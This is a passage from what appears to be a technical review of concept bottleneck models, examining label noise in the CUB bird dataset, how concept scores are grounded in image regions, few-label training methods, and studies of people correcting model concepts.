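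Across the 75 models that Debole and colleagues trained, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. Their abstract's statement that concept accuracy and quality "are not strongly correlated" therefore fits only the leakage score. Task F1 and leakage had a correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.97 on the bird dataset, but they found no such relation within either of the other datasets. The 75 models consist of five runs for each of 15 combinations of design and dataset, so the reported p-values overstate the amount of independent evidence.

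### Adding a few human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues kept CLIP's scores and trained a small layer to correct them. Their loss has a concept term for the few images per class that have human labels, a task term, and a contrastive term that makes concept scores similar for images of the same class and dissimilar for images of different classes. On the birds, concept accuracy rose from 24.4% to 63.5% and class accuracy rose by 5.6 points. On the animals, concept accuracy rose from 49.0% to 81.1% and class accuracy rose by 3.1 points. On white blood cells, they used a version of CLIP for pathology, and attribute accuracy rose from 42.6% to 64.2%.

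The contrastive term spreads the human labels to other images, but it reduces fidelity because it favours concept scores that encode the class. It pushes apart the scores of two sparrow species, even though they may share nearly all of their concepts. It also pulls together the scores of two photographs of the same species when one shows the legs and the other hides them.

*Concepts Worth Having* uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new point from labelled points near it and reports how uncertain the prediction is. The method turns each image into a feature vector with a frozen pretrained network and fits Gaussian processes for every concept to the human labels. How much a labelled image a counts towards a new image b depends on

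K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / 2ρ²),

where z_a and z_b are the feature vectors and the method learns α and ρ from the data. At a distance of ρ, the value is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. This is an advantage over the neighbour method of Hu and colleagues, whose weights always add up to 1. Neighbours at a distance of 0.9 there produce the same pseudo-label as neighbours at 0.1, with no sign that it is less reliable.

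A linear label predictor then learns from the estimated concepts of all the training images. The experiments started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time up to 340, which is 0.7% of the shapes, 1.4% of the faces, 4.8% of a set of skin lesions and 7% of the birds. The concept F1 scores were:

| Model | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, all human labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
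| Bottleneck, 340 labelled images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Label-free, no human labels | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM, no human labels | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process on CLIP features, 340 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian process on DINO features, 340 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

A few hundred human labels do better than any of the machine labels. The method uses only the feature vectors and ignores CLIP's predictions for each concept, so it does not correct the machine labels. DINO, which is trained on images without text and is a separate model from Grounding DINO, gave the best result on the birds, so that result can't depend on the ability to match images with text.

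Good pretrained features may also matter more than the Gaussian process. The bottleneck with 340 labelled images had to learn from scratch, so it is a weak comparison. A linear probe on the pretrained features is a fairer comparison. With DINO features, the probe did at least as well as the Gaussian process on the faces and the skin lesions, but the Gaussian process did better in the other six combinations of features and dataset.

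Its probabilities are also much better calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, a concept with a predicted probability of 0.8 is present about 80% of the time. The Gaussian processes had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.04, while even the bottleneck trained on all human labels had errors above 0.3.

Reliable uncertainty estimates help in deciding what to label next. In these experiments, requesting labels for the concepts with the most uncertain predictions worked better than choosing concepts at random. The program did not choose which images to label, so the experiments don't show whether doing so would reduce the labeling needed.

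Training with few human labels may take more work than necessary when the labels are class-level. Judging 112 concepts in each of 340 bird photographs takes up to 38,080 decisions. A birding expert could instead fill in one table of 200 species and 112 concepts with 22,400 decisions, which would provide class-level labels for every photograph in the dataset.

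## Audits of real annotations and studies with people

Most researchers train on class-level labels for CUB, although these match the annotators' original judgements of each photograph on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the judgements that annotators had marked as certain, about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to 84%, so annotators' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

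### Three sources of disagreement

Besides hidden body parts, majority voting and annotators' mistakes cause disagreements. When males and females of a species look different, the vote gives photographs of the less common plumage the labels of the more common one. One annotator recorded concepts about a bird's body and tail for a photograph that shows only its head.

Saralajew and colleagues consider visibility a primary cause of the disagreements, because agreement is lowest for concepts that are hard to see, such as those about tails. The direction of the disagreements suggests that visibility plays a smaller role. In 64–65% of them, the annotator recorded a concept that the class-level label marks as absent, whereas a hidden part would produce the opposite conflict. Most disagreements must therefore come from voting or mistakes. Still, "yes" labels are much rarer than "no" labels, so each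 one is more likely to be contradicted. If a fifth of the class-level labels are "yes", about 32% of those conflict with the annotator's judgement of the photograph, compared with about 15% of the "no" labels.

An encoder that exactly reproduced what the annotators recorded would score about 82% against the class-level labels. The bottleneck and the concept embedding model in the audit both scored about 95%. An encoder can reach that score, or even 100%, by recognising the species.

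Saralajew and colleagues conclude that an encoder can score well above 82% only by using cues to the species. This conclusion is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements are annotators' mistakes, and an encoder that identifies the bird's features more accurately than the annotator did could exceed 82% without those cues. Two models trained on the per-image labels agreed with the class-level labels on about 84% of pairs, slightly more than the annotators did. Training may have averaged out some individual mistakes, but predicting "no" too often would also raise agreement.

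### What the recorded concepts can support

The best classifier in the audit identified the correct species 37.5% of the time using only the per-image labels, whereas published bottleneck models often exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% a reference rather than a ceiling, partly because a photograph shows degrees of brownness or curvature that a yes-or-no label omits.

The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species, so more data might have helped. Using only the most certain labels lowered the accuracy, because it discarded too much information. The gap between 37.5% and 70% is therefore a reason to ask where the rest of the accuracy comes from, but it does not prove that a model predicts species without using its concepts.

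They looked for the rest by freezing trained models and fitting a linear probe that predicts the species from the concept scores alone. They did this for models trained on each kind of label:

| Model | Training labels | Model's own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
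| Joint bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-image labels, the embedding model is 15 points more accurate than its concept scores can explain. A probe on its concept vectors recovers the whole difference, so the missing information is in the vectors, which a person reading the scores does not see.

A plain bottleneck predicts the label only from its scores, so its 3.6-point gap with class-level labels must come from differences between the probe and the model's own label predictor. These differences may also explain part of the embedding model's 7.2-point gap in the same setting. More importantly, the class-level rows show that the scores themselves reveal a lot about the species, even after rounding.

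### Restricting the encoder to small patches

Saralajew and colleagues then asked how that information gets into the scores. They trained encoders on the class-level concept labels alone and varied how much of the image each score could use. ResNet50, a standard image network, can use nearly the whole photograph. BagNet computes each feature from one square patch, and a concept's score is the best match in any patch. The cropped photographs are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area.

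| What each score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| One 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| One 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| One 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 15.9% |

They take the drop from 72% to 43% to mean that most of the species information comes from context outside the patch. The sweep supports this only in part. Class-level labels determine the species, so an encoder that predicts them better will usually reveal more about the species. Concept accuracy falls along with the probe's accuracy, and some of the loss must occur because a tiny patch can't show a wing's shape or pattern. Saralajew and colleagues also warn that changing the image network may alter more than the field of view.

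They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, but the comparison is loose because the 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels. The same design trained on per-image labels gave 25%.

A second comparison is cleaner because only the training loss changed. Adding the task loss to the 33-pixel model raised the accuracy of species predictions based on its concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The scores carried more information about the species but represented the concepts less accurately, as the theory of joint training predicts.

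### From saliency maps to playing cards

The audit's remaining tests concern grounding, which researchers first studied with saliency maps. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for bird concepts did not highlight the relevant body parts. They used class-level labels, so the problem could have come from the labels as much as from the architecture.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* separates the two using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the task is to name the poker hand. The 52 cards appear in many combinations in the per-image versions, while in the class-level version each of six hands always consists of the same three cards. In all versions, every label is correct and concept accuracy was above 99.9%.

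With per-image labels, typically 70–80% of the positive relevance in a saliency map fell on the correct card. With class-level labels, most maps highlighted the wrong places, even though concept accuracy was slightly higher. Two exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appear in two hands with different cards. The two and the four of hearts appear only together, so the network can't learn from the training data to distinguish them. Poor grounding can therefore result from too little variety in the combinations of concepts, even when the labels are correct.

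The study's chest X-ray result, that class-level labels led to very similar maps, is weaker evidence. The class-level encoders got only 58–64% of concept values right, compared with 75% with per-image labels, so their maps may partly reflect how little they had learned. The per-image training labels were also imperfect, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports and the researchers counted unmentioned findings as absent and uncertain ones as present.

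### Changing the image instead of explaining it

Raman and colleagues changed parts of the image that should not matter, instead of using saliency maps. They began with artificial pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position is independent of the shape at another, so there is no shortcut to learn. Every model predicted all the concepts perfectly.

A program then searched for the change outside a concept's region that moved the concept's score the most. The average change in score was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for seven-layer networks. Deeper networks did worse even when the number of parameters or the field of view stayed the same. Early stopping, weight penalties and training on altered images did not solve the problem without lowering accuracy. The search can produce images unlike any real input, so these figures describe a worst case.

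A milder test compares real inputs that share one concept but differ in others. More varied training data helped here, as it did with the playing cards. Training on half of the available concept combinations reduced the measured change to 0.06 on the shapes and to 0.14 on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Raman and colleagues also prove that a network can predict a concept accurately without using that concept's region when enough other concepts are good clues to it.

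On real photographs they hid either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how far the score moved:

| Model | Birds: own region | Birds: unrelated region | Scenes: own region | Scenes: unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

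On the bird images, concept scores change by nearly the same amount whichever part is masked. Raman and colleagues recommend embedding and probabilistic models where possible, partly because they did better in the tests on artificial shapes. The bird results do not support this recommendation. These models' scores change less when an irrelevant part is masked, but they change just as little when the relevant part is masked. If a score for tail colour stays the same when the tail is hidden, it does not depend on the tail being visible.

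### Where the bird concepts come from

The 33-pixel encoder in the audit makes grounding easier to check, because the patch that produced each score is known. Saralajew and colleagues trained it once with each kind of label and recorded how often the highest-scoring patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part. When training with per-image labels, they gave uncertain judgements less weight, down to a tenth for those marked "not observable".

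| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the encoder relies mostly on the head for every concept, because the head is the best clue to the species and the species determines all the labels. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut but don't remove it. A random patch would land that close to a given part roughly 7% of the time, so even the better encoder does no better than chance on tails and legs. The test also covers only concepts that the encoder correctly predicted as present, so it can't be used to explain false alarms.

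In the last test, the researchers blurred the relevant body part and measured how far the concept score fell. For the 33-pixel encoder with class-level labels, the average drop was 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, 0.355 more than when they blurred a patch in a random place. But the drop was 0.755 for parts of the head and only 0.135 for other parts.

The concept embedding model's concept scores fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than with a random patch, yet its predicted species changed in 19.4% of these cases. Someone watching the concept scores would have had little idea why. The small drop may understate the change in the underlying logits, because a probability near 1 barely moves even when its logit changes a lot. For example, when a logit falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982.

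Saralajew and colleagues did not test how much this bad grounding spoils corrections.

### What simulated experts can test

An audit can show that two labels conflict, but often can't show which is right. *Measuring What Matters* instead uses artificial data whose true concepts and labelling rule are known. One task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. No people took part. The corrections came from the true values, from a simulated expert that is right 80% of the time on every concept, or from a language model.

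With the full list of relevant concepts, replacing all of a plain bottleneck's uncertain concepts with their true values raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. A second list imitated annotators who had seen only six of the ten foot shapes. With this list, correction raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, below the ordinary network. The corrected model classified 92% of robots with familiar foot shapes correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar ones, because nobody can correct a concept missing from the list.

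When CLIP supplied the labels, replacing the models' concept predictions with the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the predictions to yes or no, without correcting them, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the harm came largely from losing the information in the unrounded scores.

The simulated expert and the language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved 11%. The language model was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. An annotator's average accuracy can likewise be misleading if the mistakes fall on the concepts that matter most.

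A second task, checking Sudoku boards, shows how small concept errors add up. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. If a model misjudges each one independently 1% of the time, it makes at least one mistake on 24% of boards. At a 3% error rate, it does so on 56%. The benchmark required 99% accuracy on the boards a model decided by itself, and people decided the rest. A plain bottleneck saved 80% of the work at the original image resolution and 59% at a lower one.

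### What real participants did

Simulated corrections, including those of Koh and colleagues, assume that somebody looks at every selected concept and enters a value. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested what people actually do, with results from 705 online participants. Two earlier studies they review had 13 and 15 people per condition.

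In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Everyone judged ten items without feedback. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that participants could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

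| Help | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People did better with the model's concepts than with no support, but not significantly better overall than with the model's answer alone in either experiment. Concepts did help on emails the model got wrong, where 68% of the judgements by people who saw them were right, against 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

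The paper's claim that interactive concepts can beat a bare answer depends on a subgroup. Of the 86 people who could change the sparrow concepts, 30 never did. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, compared with 79% for a bare answer, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). People who choose to use the feature may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no such difference for emails, which is a reasonable point, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

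Participants also corrected far fewer concepts than a simulated expert would. They changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones, and 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones. Some of these changes were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to explore.

For sparrows, people were right in 88% of the trials in which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, there was no benefit (82% and 83%). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts, which include vague ones such as "operational tone". Another explanation is that corrections could do little, on average, to improve the email model's predictions. Its label predictor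 was about 93% accurate on the test emails when given the recorded concepts and 92.3% when given the predicted ones.

Concept errors may also make people reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could see but not change the concepts became less likely to accept a correct answer as the number of concept errors rose, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and neither trend was significant by itself.

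Another weakness of the sparrow experiment is that the researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those failures were in the group without help, so the people who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look less valuable than it was.

### How far the bird results reach

*Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 use CUB. The animal dataset is next with 22, and only six papers use the knee X-rays. The survey checked the ten most common datasets for four problems: noisy labels, missing values, subjective concepts, and no practical reason to correct anything. Only CUB and a collection of restaurant reviews have all four.

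The 82% and 37.5% therefore describe CUB and its 112 concepts, with no reason to expect the same values elsewhere. Playing cards with perfect labels produced a similar failure, so the head shortcut has a more general cause. Any dataset that copies labels across a class is at risk, including the animal dataset. Adding random flips to CUB would not have revealed the problem, because random flips don't depend on which parts a photograph shows.

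Real annotations also limit studies with people. A participant can't sensibly correct the label "striped chest" when the photograph shows the bird from behind, so Bogani and colleagues had to choose 20 sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were visible and check the labels by hand. Their results show what people can do with concepts checked in this way.

The knee X-rays have labels for each image, so an encoder can't predict every concept by recognising a class. It could still predict a bone spur at one site from a spur at another, because the findings tend to occur together. An audit like the one on CUB would need a second reading of the concepts that only one radiologist judged, and marks on the images showing where each finding is.
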